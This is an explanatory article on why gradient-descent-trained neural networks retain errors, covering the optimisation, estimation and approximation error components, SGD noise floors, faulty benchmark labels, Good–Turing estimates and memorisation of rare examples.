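# Why neural networks trained by gradient descent keep making errors

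## How a network learns from its errors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, which may represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and passes them through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by parameters called weights, adds parameters called biases, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the results. A toy network has a few dozen parameters and a large language model has billions, far too many to set by hand. Instead, a training program compares the network's outputs with known answers and repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to bring the outputs closer to those answers. It usually does this by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close variant.

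Networks trained this way still get some inputs wrong, even when their test scores are excellent. People often say that "the error rate can be reduced but not eliminated", where the error rate is the share of inputs the network gets wrong. Whether that is true depends on where the errors come from and how broadly "eliminated" is meant.

### The loss and the update

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, which measures how far the output is from the target on an example. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines two averages of the loss. The empirical risk, or training loss, is the mean loss on the n training examples. The population risk, or expected loss, is the mean loss over new examples drawn from the training distribution, the probability distribution that produced the training examples. The population risk is the one that matters to a user, but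 only the empirical risk can be calculated, because nobody has the whole distribution.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. SGD draws a random batch of training examples, averages their gradients and takes a small step the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × batch gradient

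Then it draws another batch and repeats. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, analyse the simplest version, with one example per batch and a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at step t. Training uses small random batches to reduce computation. With n examples and d parameters, an exact gradient takes work proportional to n × d, while a one-example gradient takes work proportional to d. But the steps are noisy, because a single batch gives only a rough estimate of the slope over the full training set.

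One update is easy to do by hand. Suppose a classifier has to tell from a thermometer reading x, in degrees Celsius, whether the water in a tank is liquid (label 1) or frozen (label 0). It has a single weight w and gives "liquid" the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wx))

which is above one half whenever w × x is positive. The logistic loss is −ln p if the water is in fact liquid and −ln(1 − p) if it is frozen, and its slope with respect to w works out as (p − label) × x.

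Suppose w starts at −0.5, which makes the network predict that warm water is frozen. The first batch holds one example, liquid water at 2 degrees. Then w × x is −1, p is 0.269 and the loss is 1.313. The gradient is (0.269 − 1) × 2 = −1.462. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is −0.5 + 0.146 = −0.354. On the same example, p rises to 0.330 and the loss falls to 1.108.

The answer is still wrong because p is still below one half. If the same example comes up three more times, w moves to −0.220, then −0.098, then 0.012, and the output becomes correct only after the last of these updates, the fourth overall.

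### Why training does not count mistakes

During the first three updates the number of mistakes stayed at one. A procedure that followed the slope of that number would have found a slope of zero and never changed the weights. This holds for any network because, as *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020) explains, the share of training mistakes is piecewise constant in the weights, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Methods other than gradient descent could try to minimise the count directly, but the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that this is NP-hard even for linear rules, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Training therefore lowers a smooth substitute, in the hope that the number of mistakes falls with it.

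Lowering a network's average logistic loss lowers the maximum share of examples it can get wrong. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.693, so the error rate on a set of examples can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.693. If the average loss is 0.01, at most about 1.4% of the answers are wrong.

But the loss and the number of errors can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 examples right, at a loss of 0.01 each, and one badly wrong, at a loss of 5. Its average loss is 0.060. A second model gets 98 right at a loss of 0.01 each and two narrowly wrong at 0.7 each. It makes twice as many errors, but its average loss is 0.024, so it is the better model by the measure that SGD lowers. In the tank example, the loss never reaches zero even when every answer is right, because −ln p stays positive for any finite weight, though its slope with respect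 to the weight approaches zero as p nears 1.

### Training error, test error and worst-case error

Training error is the error rate on the examples used in training, and test error is the error rate on other examples from the same distribution. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) recall a standard result in *Beyond Statistical Learning*: for parameters fixed in advance, the gap between training loss and expected loss shrinks roughly as one over the square root of n, the number of training examples, so a hundred times more data makes the gap ten times smaller. But training chooses parameters because they do well on the same examples used to measure training error, so that error tends to be too low. A held-out test set avoids this problem, provided that nobody uses it to choose between models.

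Worst-case error is the error on the input where the model does worst, however rare that input is. If a network fails only on one input that turns up once in ten million cases, its error rate is 0.00001% but its worst-case error is 100%. An ordinary test will almost certainly miss that input, and SGD will do little to correct the failure because the input adds almost nothing to the average loss. György and colleagues, who argue that deductive reasoning should aim for correctness on every input, stress that the statistical guarantee covers only average error, and only on distributions close to the training distribution.

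### Four parts of what remains

Call the error that is left when training ends the residual error. To see what it consists of, compare four predictors: the best one conceivable, the best one that the chosen type of network can express, the one that fits the training data best, and the one that training in fact delivered. Each is at least as good as the next by some standard, and the gaps between their expected losses add up exactly:

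expected loss of the trained network = irreducible + approximation + estimation + optimisation

The first term is the loss of the best possible predictor, which statisticians call the Bayes risk. The last three come from Bottou and Bousquet. The tank can illustrate each term.

| Part | How it arises in the tank | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | Some tanks hold salt water that freezes at −5 °C, and the thermometer does not tell which. At −3 °C either answer may be right. | A more informative input, such as a salinity reading |
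| Approximation | All tanks hold salt water, but a one-weight classifier can only switch its answer at 0 °C, whatever the weight. | A more expressive model; here one bias is enough |
| Estimation | The classifier has a bias, but the training readings are all at −20 °C or 2 °C, so the switch could lie anywhere between. | More training data, above all near the switch |
| Optimisation | Training stops after three updates, with w still at −0.098. | Longer or better training |

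These remedies can conflict. A larger family of functions lowers the approximation error but, in the classical account, raises the estimation error, because more functions fit the same data. Stopping the minimisation early raises the optimisation error but frees computing time for more examples. Bottou and Bousquet analysed this trade-off for models that are linear in their parameters, with a convex loss (one with a single valley). When computing time was the limiting factor, SGD was the worst of their methods at minimising the training loss but among the best at reaching a low test error. In that case, it makes sense to accept some optimisation error. The classical account fits very large networks less well. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that the trade-off suggests learning should be impossible for some architectures in use, but does not prove it, and that networks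 with far more parameters than data points need not generalise badly.

Usually nobody can say how large each part is in practice, because the best conceivable predictor is unknown. Two studies avoided this problem by building tasks where some of the parts had to be zero.

Michaud, Liu and Tegmark (2022), in *Precision Machine Learning*, trained networks to compute x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃ from the six input numbers. The formula has no noise, so the irreducible part of the error is zero. A network with 12 hidden units can compute it to any accuracy, so the approximation part is practically zero too. Computer arithmetic would allow an error near 10⁻¹⁶. Training with Adam, a common variant of SGD, reached about 10⁻², and a more elaborate optimiser combined with training in stages reached about 10⁻⁴. To get closer, some weights must grow without limit while others shrink in an exact ratio, and training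 does not achieve this. This is a very clear case of optimisation error, but it concerns precision, and a classifier has the much easier task of landing on the right side of a threshold.

The other study, in Rosenfeld's *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. He split it in two, trained a "teacher" network on one half and had it label the other. He then trained "student" networks of seven sizes on those labels. The teacher's labels follow from the image by a fixed rule, so the irreducible part of the error was zero. The four largest students were big enough to copy the teacher exactly, so for them the approximation part was zero too. They still made errors, and the error curve flattened before the students reached the teacher's size. Their remaining error had to come from finite data or from the training procedure,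 but the experiment does not show how much came from each.

Theory doesn't help much in separating the two. The training loss of a deep network is generally not convex, and Jiao and colleagues point out that reaching a point where the gradient is zero does not limit how far the loss may be from its lowest possible value. Many of the error bounds they review set the optimisation error to zero and apply to the best fit to the data, with no account of how to find it.

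### What a clean test can show

Suppose a network completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. Any higher error rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is an upper limit with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

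If a network makes no errors in 3,000 trials, that result is still compatible with an error rate as high as 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion requests. Lowering that limit to one in a million requires three million trials without an error, and no number of trials can lower it to zero.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same statistics to safety tests of AI models and finds that 299 prompts with no harmful response are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% at this standard. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for that but nearly useless for rare failures. A run of all 520 with no harmful response is 77% as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it hardly helps to distinguish the two rates.

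All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that the test inputs resemble those the network will receive in use. Three thousand rewordings of ten questions, for example, do not count as three thousand independent trials. A test can also provide more than a count of failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each query would produce the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, and the forecasts held for up to a thousand times more queries than the test had used. Such forecasts help developers anticipate failures but cannot certify that there are none. That requires a proof or a test of every possible input, which is feasible only when the set of inputs is small.

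### Two forms of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that no trained network can reach zero error. The tank classifier is a counterexample. After the fourth update, gradient descent has given it a positive weight, and if the tanks hold pure water, it gives the right answer at every reading except exactly 0 °C, where it is undecided. The task is trivial, and a defender of the strong form could reply that the claim doesn't cover tasks like this, but would then have to specify which tasks it does cover.

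György and colleagues consider it clearly impossible to generalise to every new input when only data define the right answer, as in recognising images or speech. When explicit rules define it, as in deduction, they hold that flawless performance is achievable, "as formal systems demonstrate". But a formal system that never errs shows only that the task has a perfect solution, not that SGD can find that solution from examples.

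The weak form of the claim is that on open-ended tasks learned from finite samples, some error remains at any feasible scale. "Open-ended" here means that nobody can list the inputs or write down the rule. When the input does not determine the answer, the claim is true for every method, because part of the error is irreducible. When the input does determine the answer, whether the claim holds is an empirical question about how fast the other three parts of the error fall as data, model size and computing time grow. Rosenfeld conjectures that a suitable learner could reach the lower limit of error, which is zero without noise, on a finite amount of data, if the data have a limited "bandwidth" in roughly the sense that a sound recording does. If that held for realistic tasks at a feasible scale, the weak form would be false for them.

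Gradient descent appears in neither form. Of the four parts, only the optimisation error is by definition due to the training procedure. The procedure can also affect the estimation error, because a large network can often fit its training data in many ways, and the procedure determines which one the network learns.

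## Where gradient descent stops short

SGD leaves optimisation error for three main reasons. The gradient shrinks as the answers improve, the gradients of different examples can cancel, and the random choice of batches keeps the parameters moving around the best point. Training can overcome all three on the examples it uses, at least in large networks, but the trained network still makes errors on new inputs.

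### A gradient that fades

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. With two classes it is the logistic loss from the tank example. A network first computes a raw score for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a score is

slope = predicted probability − target

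where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the slope is −0.4 and the update raises that score. At a probability of 0.99 the slope is −0.01, which makes the correction forty times weaker.

The margin of an example measures how safely the network gets it right. For a classifier with a single score, such as the tank classifier's w × x, the margin is the score when the label is 1 and the negative of the score when the label is 0. A positive margin means a correct answer. At margin m, the size of the slope is 1 / (1 + eᵐ).

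| Margin | Probability given to the correct answer | Size of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.9933 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

The gradient on the score from an example at margin 10 is about 11,000 times smaller than from an example at margin 0. But an example that the network gets badly wrong, at margin −5, keeps almost the full gradient. The shrinking gradient therefore slows learning after the answers are right, including the learning of any further features from those examples, but it doesn't stop training from correcting mistakes in the training set.

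The tank classifier shows how slow this is. Suppose training repeats the example of liquid water at 2 degrees, with a step size of 0.1 and a starting margin of zero. The loss falls to 0.01 after roughly 260 updates, to 0.001 after 2,500 and to 0.0001 after 25,000. Each update raises the margin m by 0.4 times the slope, which is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large. So eᵐ grows by about 0.4 per update, and m grows like the logarithm of the number of updates t. The loss is also close to e⁻ᵐ, so it falls as 1/t.

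Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that linear classifiers behave this way on any linearly separable data, meaning data that some linear rule classifies perfectly. With a small enough fixed step size, gradient descent on the full training set drives the loss towards zero in proportion to 1/t after t steps. No finite weights bring the loss to zero, so the weights grow without limit, in proportion to ln t.

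Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten makes its probabilities more extreme but changes none of its answers. The answers depend only on the direction of the weights, meaning their proportions to one another. Soudry and colleagues found that this direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. For almost all datasets, the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of updates, so halving it means squaring that number, for example from a thousand to a million. The boundary keeps moving during this time, so the answers to new inputs near it can still change long after the classifier has stopped making mistakes on the training examples.

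The fixed step size is partly responsible for the slow convergence. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) divided each step by the size of the gradient, so that the steps didn't shrink with it. For linear models with an exponential loss, they proved that the margin then approaches its maximum at a rate of ln t / √t. Ignoring constants, this gives 0.014 after a million updates, compared with 0.072 for a fixed step size. Changing the shape of the loss would not have helped, because losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, already have the best fixed-step rate in the family they analysed. It is less clear whether normalised steps bring the same gain in deep networks, though their numerical results were encouraging.

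### Gradients that cancel

Training comes to rest when the average gradient is zero, and the average can be zero while the gradient of every single example is large. Take the tanks again, some of which hold salt water. Suppose the training set contains ten readings of −3 °C, seven from tanks of liquid salt water (label 1) and three from tanks of frozen fresh water (label 0). The input is the same each time, so the network has to give the same probability p of "liquid" to all ten. Each liquid tank contributes a slope of p − 1 and each frozen tank a slope of p. The total is

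7(p − 1) + 3p = 10p − 7

which is zero at p = 0.7. At that point the seven liquid tanks pull the score up by 0.3 each and the three frozen tanks pull it down by 0.7 each. The total is 2.1 in both directions, and training settles there.

The network now answers "liquid" every time and is wrong in three cases out of ten. Its average loss is 0.611, the lowest any predictor can reach on these ten readings from the temperature alone, and its predicted probability of 0.7 matches the frequency of liquid. The mistakes are irreducible error and would remain even with a perfect optimiser.

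Cancellation is a failure of optimisation only when other parameters would suit both sides of the conflict. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how much the examples conflict in language models of 14 million to 472 million parameters. They trained the models to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in ordinary web text. The loss fell quickly at first, but its decline slowed abruptly after about 5,000 updates. According to their fitted rates, doubling the number of updates from then on lowered the loss by only 0.9% in the smallest model and 2.4% in the largest.

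To find out why, they compared the loss on each token at two points in training and calculated how much of the total change cancelled out. If the loss falls by 3 on one token and rises by 2 on another, the total change is 5 but the net improvement is only 1, so 80% of the change has cancelled. During the slowdown this share rose from 50% to 95%, which by itself makes the net improvement ten times smaller. The individual changes also shrank, but only by a factor of 1.5, so in these models cancellation slowed training much more than the shrinking did.

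Larger models had less of this conflict after the slowdown. Mircea and colleagues think this is because more parameters leave more directions in which one change can improve predictions for many tokens at once. They suggest that a training method might reduce the conflict directly, without a larger model, but leave this to future work. It's hard to say how much such a method could help. Some conflict is unavoidable because the same opening words can continue in different ways, and the paper's measure doesn't separate this from the conflict that could be avoided.

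### Noise from random batches

At p = 0.7 the average gradient is zero, but the gradient of a randomly chosen reading is either −0.3 or 0.7. SGD with one example per batch therefore moves away from the best point as soon as it gets there. If the step size stays fixed, the parameters keep jumping around that point and the loss stays above its minimum.

The simplest case has an exact formula. Let θ be the distance of a single parameter from its best value, and let the loss exceed its minimum by ½aθ², where a is the curvature. The true gradient is aθ. A random batch gives aθ + ε, where ε is an error with mean zero and variance v. With step size s, the update is

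new θ = (1 − s·a)θ − s·ε

Now let V be the average of θ² over many runs. Because ε is independent of θ, the cross term averages out:

new V = (1 − s·a)²V + s²v

In the long run V stops changing. Setting the new V equal to the old one gives V = s·v / (a(2 − s·a)), and the average excess loss is

½·a·V = s·v / (2(2 − s·a))

This requires s·a to be below 2, since otherwise each step overshoots by more than the last. With a = v = 1, the excess loss is 0.0263 at a step size of 0.1 and 0.0025 at a step size of 0.01. In the lecture *Stochasticity and Parellelism*, Grosse (2022) gives the same formula for many parameters at once and calls the result the noise floor.

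Reaching a lower floor takes more time. The part of the excess loss due to the starting point shrinks by a factor of (1 − s·a)² with each update, so cutting it a thousandfold takes 33 updates at a step size of 0.1 and 344 at 0.01. A batch ten times larger lowers the floor tenfold, because it divides v by ten, but it needs ten times as many gradients per update. The usual compromise is to begin with large steps and shrink them later. If the step size falls in proportion to 1/t, starting from a suitable value, the floor disappears and the excess loss falls roughly as 1/t. Grosse points out that no method can beat this rate when every gradient has fresh, independent noise. To that extent, the shortfall comes from limited information, and another algorithm would not remove it.

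Similar reasoning holds for other convex losses. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, recall a standard bound:

excess loss after t updates ≤ (1 − s·μ)ᵗ × (starting distance)² + s·σ²

Here μ measures the curvature and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of the gradient noise. The first term goes to zero over time, but the second remains unless the step size also goes to zero.

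They then tested how far this reasoning applies to language model pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 20 tokens per parameter and tuned the peak step size separately for each schedule. The final loss was 2.711 with a constant step size and 2.590 with the most common schedule, which lowers the step size along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. Lowering it in a straight line to zero gave 2.571. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct next token was 6.6% with the constant schedule and 7.6% with the straight-line schedule.

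The advantage of lowering the step size to zero grew with the length of training. A model trained this way on 80 tokens per parameter had a lower loss than one trained on 200 with the step size lowered only to a tenth, and it used 60% less computation. In very short runs of 2 tokens per parameter, however, lowering the step size to zero made the results worse. This is consistent with the bound, because the starting distance matters more than the noise in a short run.

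Other experiments also point to noise as the cause. *Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning via Trajectory Invariance Principle* (2025) uses a formula by Qiu and colleagues to predict how much the loss will fall when the step size drops to zero, and reports that the predictions agree with the falls observed in training. The predicted fall is one quarter of the step size times the noise variance, adjusted for the way the optimiser rescales gradients and divided by the batch size. The single-parameter formula above reduces to the same form, s·v/4, when s·a is small. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) suppressed most of the noise with a very large batch size of 4,096. There, a constant step size with weight averaging generally did better than cosine decay, except in the shortest runs.

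The curvature of a real network's loss, unlike that of a parabola, changes during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) used the whole training set for every update, which removes sampling noise. The curvature in the most sharply curved direction rose to about 2/s, where the single-parameter formula breaks down. It then stayed near that value while the loss went up and down from one update to the next but fell over longer periods. When they reduced the step size, the curvature started to rise again. With random batches, the curvature does not settle at 2/s, but it still depends on the step size and the batch size. The step size therefore influences both where in parameter space training ends up and how much the parameters jump around there.

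This may matter more to users than the noise floor does. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with a step size that stayed constant to the end. The models' loss was 0.071 and 0.127 higher, respectively, than with the best decaying schedule. But after further training on example answers, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on the average of three benchmarks, which test instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. Yano and colleagues found that the constant step size had left the models in regions of lower curvature, which they believe makes later training easier. The gain for the smaller model is slight, but the result suggests that a lower pretraining loss does not always mean fewer errors in the finished model.

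### Perfect fits that still fail

If optimisation were the main source of error, a network that fits its training set perfectly should make few errors elsewhere. Large networks often do fit perfectly, so this is easy to check. Microsoft Research's *A Deep Learning Theory* describes a proof that SGD can find the lowest possible training loss in several standard types of network. The number of parameters has to be polynomial in the number of training examples (it may grow like a fixed power of that number), and the computing time is then polynomial too. In such networks the gradient stays large as long as the loss is large, so training cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. The guarantee does not cover networks that are much deeper than they are wide, where SGD can fail to approach the best fit unless training is restarted from enough random points.

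As described there, the proof's only condition on the training examples is that none are duplicates, so it holds even if the labels make no sense. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that ordinary image networks can reach zero training error on randomly assigned labels. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so with ten equally common classes such a network will be wrong on about 90% of new examples, no better than guessing, even though the optimisation succeeded completely.

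Perfect fitting also removes the noise floor. If every training example has zero gradient at the solution, every batch does too, so further updates leave the parameters unchanged. Grosse separates the noise into a part due to inconsistent labels, which stays, and a part due to the choice of batch, which vanishes as the parameters approach the solution. In the single-parameter example, suppose the noise variance is θ² instead of a constant 1. With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the average of θ² by 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The excess loss falls a thousandfold in 35 updates and keeps falling without reducing the step size. With the logistic loss, the noise vanishes only in the limit because no finite weights bring the gradient to zero.

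Soudry and colleagues tracked a network through a very long training run on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained it using SGD with a constant step size and momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

| Passes through the training set | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
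| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation columns refer to images outside the training set. Better optimisation clearly helped early on, when the validation error fell from 12.4% to 9.1%. The next tenfold increase in training cut the training loss by a factor of almost 70 and removed the last training mistakes, but the validation error only fell to 8.9%. The validation loss more than doubled over the whole run, even as the number of errors fell. As the weights grow, the network becomes more confident in all its answers, and this raises the loss on those that are still wrong. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using the validation loss to decide when to stop.

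Nearly nine images in a hundred are therefore misclassified for reasons other than a failure to fit the training data. The training procedure may still contribute to these mistakes by affecting the estimation error. Soudry and colleagues found that, on a simple artificial dataset, Adam separated the classes without a mistake but, unlike gradient descent, did not approach the maximum-margin boundary. Models trained with different optimisers can both reach zero training error and still classify new inputs differently.

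Language models in pretraining, by contrast, are far from fitting their data perfectly. The best loss in the comparison by Bergsma and colleagues was 2.571 per token. Some of that loss is irreducible uncertainty about the next word, but conflicting gradients and sampling noise continue to matter throughout training.

An experiment by Nakkiran and colleagues (2021), which Grosse describes, suggests that optimisation may also matter more for image classifiers than their perfect fit to the training data implies. They trained one network on 50,000 synthetic images, repeated 100 times, and another on 5 million different images, each seen once, so both processed the same total number of images. The error on new images was nearly the same for both until the first network had almost fitted its training set. Up to that point, having fewer images did little harm, and the error depended mainly on how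 fast the network learned from fresh data. Grosse calls this an empirical conjecture without a proof. He also notes that it is often easy to lower the training loss much faster than current algorithms do, but that this rarely reduces the error on new examples.

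## What finite data and limited size leave unlearned

A network that fits its training data perfectly can still make errors on new data, as Soudry and colleagues' network did on 8.9% of unseen CIFAR-10 images. Such errors can come from wrong labels or from cases that are rare or missing in the training data. In other networks, especially language models, limited size causes additional errors.

### Wrong labels and faulty tests

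An error rate counts disagreements between a network's answers and the labels, so it is only as accurate as the labels. Some labels are false, and some images have no single correct label. If a photograph shows a dog chasing a ball and the list of classes includes both, the answer "ball" counts as an error when the label is "dog", even though better training could not correct it.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. A program flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where they reviewed a random sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it over the alternatives. About half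 of the reviewed labels were wrong by this standard.

By this count, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The share was 0.15% in MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, 0.54% in CIFAR-10, 5.8% in ImageNet, which contains photographs in a thousand classes, and 10.1% in QuickDraw, which contains quick sketches. The true shares may be higher, because the workers never saw the labels that the program had not flagged. In ImageNet, they agreed on a replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 wrong labels. In 597 cases they found both the old label and the suggested one in the picture, in 293 they found neither, and in the other 598 no answer had a majority.

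Wrong labels therefore explain little of the 8.9% error on CIFAR-10, perhaps one mistake in sixteen. They account for a larger share as networks improve. If 3% of the test labels are wrong and a network misclassifies 1% of the images, its measured error rate will be about 4%, with three quarters of that due to the wrong labels.

Random labeling mistakes in the training set do less harm than systematic ones. If ten of a hundred very similar photographs of tigers are labeled "cheetah", the network learns the majority answer, as with the tank readings at −3 °C, and here the majority is right. But if most photographs of a certain kind carry the same wrong label, the network learns the mistake. Northcutt and colleagues found that the errors in the collections they studied were mostly systematic. They also found that, on ImageNet pictures with corrected labels, larger networks agreed with the original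 wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and with the corrected label less often. This did not change the overall ranking of the networks, but the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of such pictures rose by 6%.

Tests that run a program or compare a final result can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and tests check the fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the whole set. The rest of the set is probably in better shape, because the auditors picked problems with many failures. They also found that leading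 models had seen some of the problems in training, which would make the models' scores too high.

Four months later Epoch AI, a research institute, released a corrected edition of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. According to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. As a model improves, faulty problems make up a growing share of those it still fails, so the last few per cent of error on a test are the least trustworthy part of the score.

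### The chance of meeting something new

Even a training set with perfect labels leaves things out. One can use the set itself to estimate how much it leaves out. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s.

Suppose a birdwatcher has taken 10,000 photographs, and 300 of them each show a species that appears in no other photograph. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next photograph shows a new species is 300/10,000, or 3%.

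To see why, let pₓ be the probability that a photograph shows species x. The species is missing from n photographs with probability (1 − pₓ)ⁿ, and the next photograph shows it with probability pₓ. Adding this up over all species gives the expected probability of meeting a new one:

U(n) = Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ

The species appears exactly once with probability n·pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n photographs could be the one that shows it. Adding up over all species and dividing by n gives the expected share of photographs whose species appears only once:

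S(n) = Σ pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is exactly U(n − 1), the probability of meeting something new after one photograph fewer. One photograph makes very little difference. Subtracting the two sums gives

S(n) − U(n) = Σ pₓ · pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹

Since n·pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so pₓ(1 − pₓ)ⁿ⁻¹ can't exceed 1/n. The pₓ add up to 1, so the whole difference is between 0 and 1/n. Lee and Böhme (2024) carry this further in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, showing that the expected share of unseen things depends almost entirely on how many things appear once, twice, three times and so on in the sample, with little further effect from the unknown distribution.

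These are averages, and the estimate from a single sample can be far off. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) uses the estimate to derive a lower bound on the false statements of certain language models, and gives a guarantee of its accuracy for any distribution. With a million examples, the estimate is within 0.63 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. With 10,000, the margin is 6.3 points, which is more than the birdwatcher's 3%. When the chance of something new is tiny, even an error of a small fraction of a percentage point can make the estimate several times too high or too low. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator avoids such large relative errors for every distribution.

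A network's error rate can be lower than its chance of meeting something new. For example, a network that only has to tell birds from aeroplanes will recognise most new species as birds. It is likely to err on a new case when nothing else in the training data indicates the answer.

### Why rare cases call for memorising

Networks tend to fit all the examples that appear just once in the training set, including freak cases and wrong labels. Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner has to do this to get close to the lowest possible error, even though it seems useless for new inputs.

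He treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as birds in flight, birds in foliage and close-ups of birds. Some are common, and a long tail of others is rare. He assumes that a learner cannot do well on many of the subpopulations until it has seen an example from them. Suppose that one of the n training examples is the only one of its kind. If its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all inputs, learning its label will help the learner classify similar inputs later. If similar inputs will practically never recur, learning the label is useless but does almost no harm. The learner cannot tell from a single example which case it is in, so its best policy is to learn the labels of all such examples.

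Feldman's main result puts a price on doing otherwise. In its simplest form,

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the average frequency of a thing that appeared exactly once in the training set. He works out a case with 50,000 different items and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. This is Zipf's law, which word frequencies roughly follow. About 17% of the training examples then appear only once. By the Good–Turing argument, the next input also has a 17% chance of being new. If there are ten equally common classes and no other clue, the learner guesses and is wrong nine times out of ten, so even the best learner has an error rate of about 0.17 × 0.9, or 15%.

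In this example τ is 0.47/n, which is less than 1/n because many of the items seen once were rarer than that and appeared in the data by chance. A learner that does not memorise must also guess on the items seen once, which adds 0.17n × 0.9 × 0.47/n, or about 7 percentage points, and brings its error rate to roughly 22%.

The 15% is all estimation error. None of it is irreducible, because every item has one fixed label. No change to gradient descent would remove it, since the labels of the missing items are not in the data, but more data would. The chance of meeting a new item falls from 17% to 2.4% with ten times as many examples, and to about one in a million with a hundred times as many. It falls this fast only because the list ends after 50,000 items. If the list were infinite, with frequencies proportional to 1/i², the chance would shrink as 1/√n, so a hundred times more data would cut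 it tenfold, and no finite amount would bring it to zero. Whether more data can eliminate this kind of error therefore depends on whether the number of relevant cases in the world is finite, and how large it is.

The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. If a mislabelled image of a tiger has many similar images with correct labels, the learner doesn't need to memorise the wrong label and may do better without it. If the image is the only example of its kind, its label is still the best evidence available, as long as most labels are right, so the learner has to accept it even though it is wrong.

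Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They measured how far a network memorises an example as

P(right answer after training with the example) − P(right answer after training without it)

If a network classifies an image correctly 95% of the time when trained with it and 20% of the time when trained without it, the image's memorization value is the difference, 0.75. Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs, because each image needs its own set of networks trained without it. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. They trained each network on a random 70% of the training images, so for any given image they could compare the about 30% of networks trained without it with the rest.

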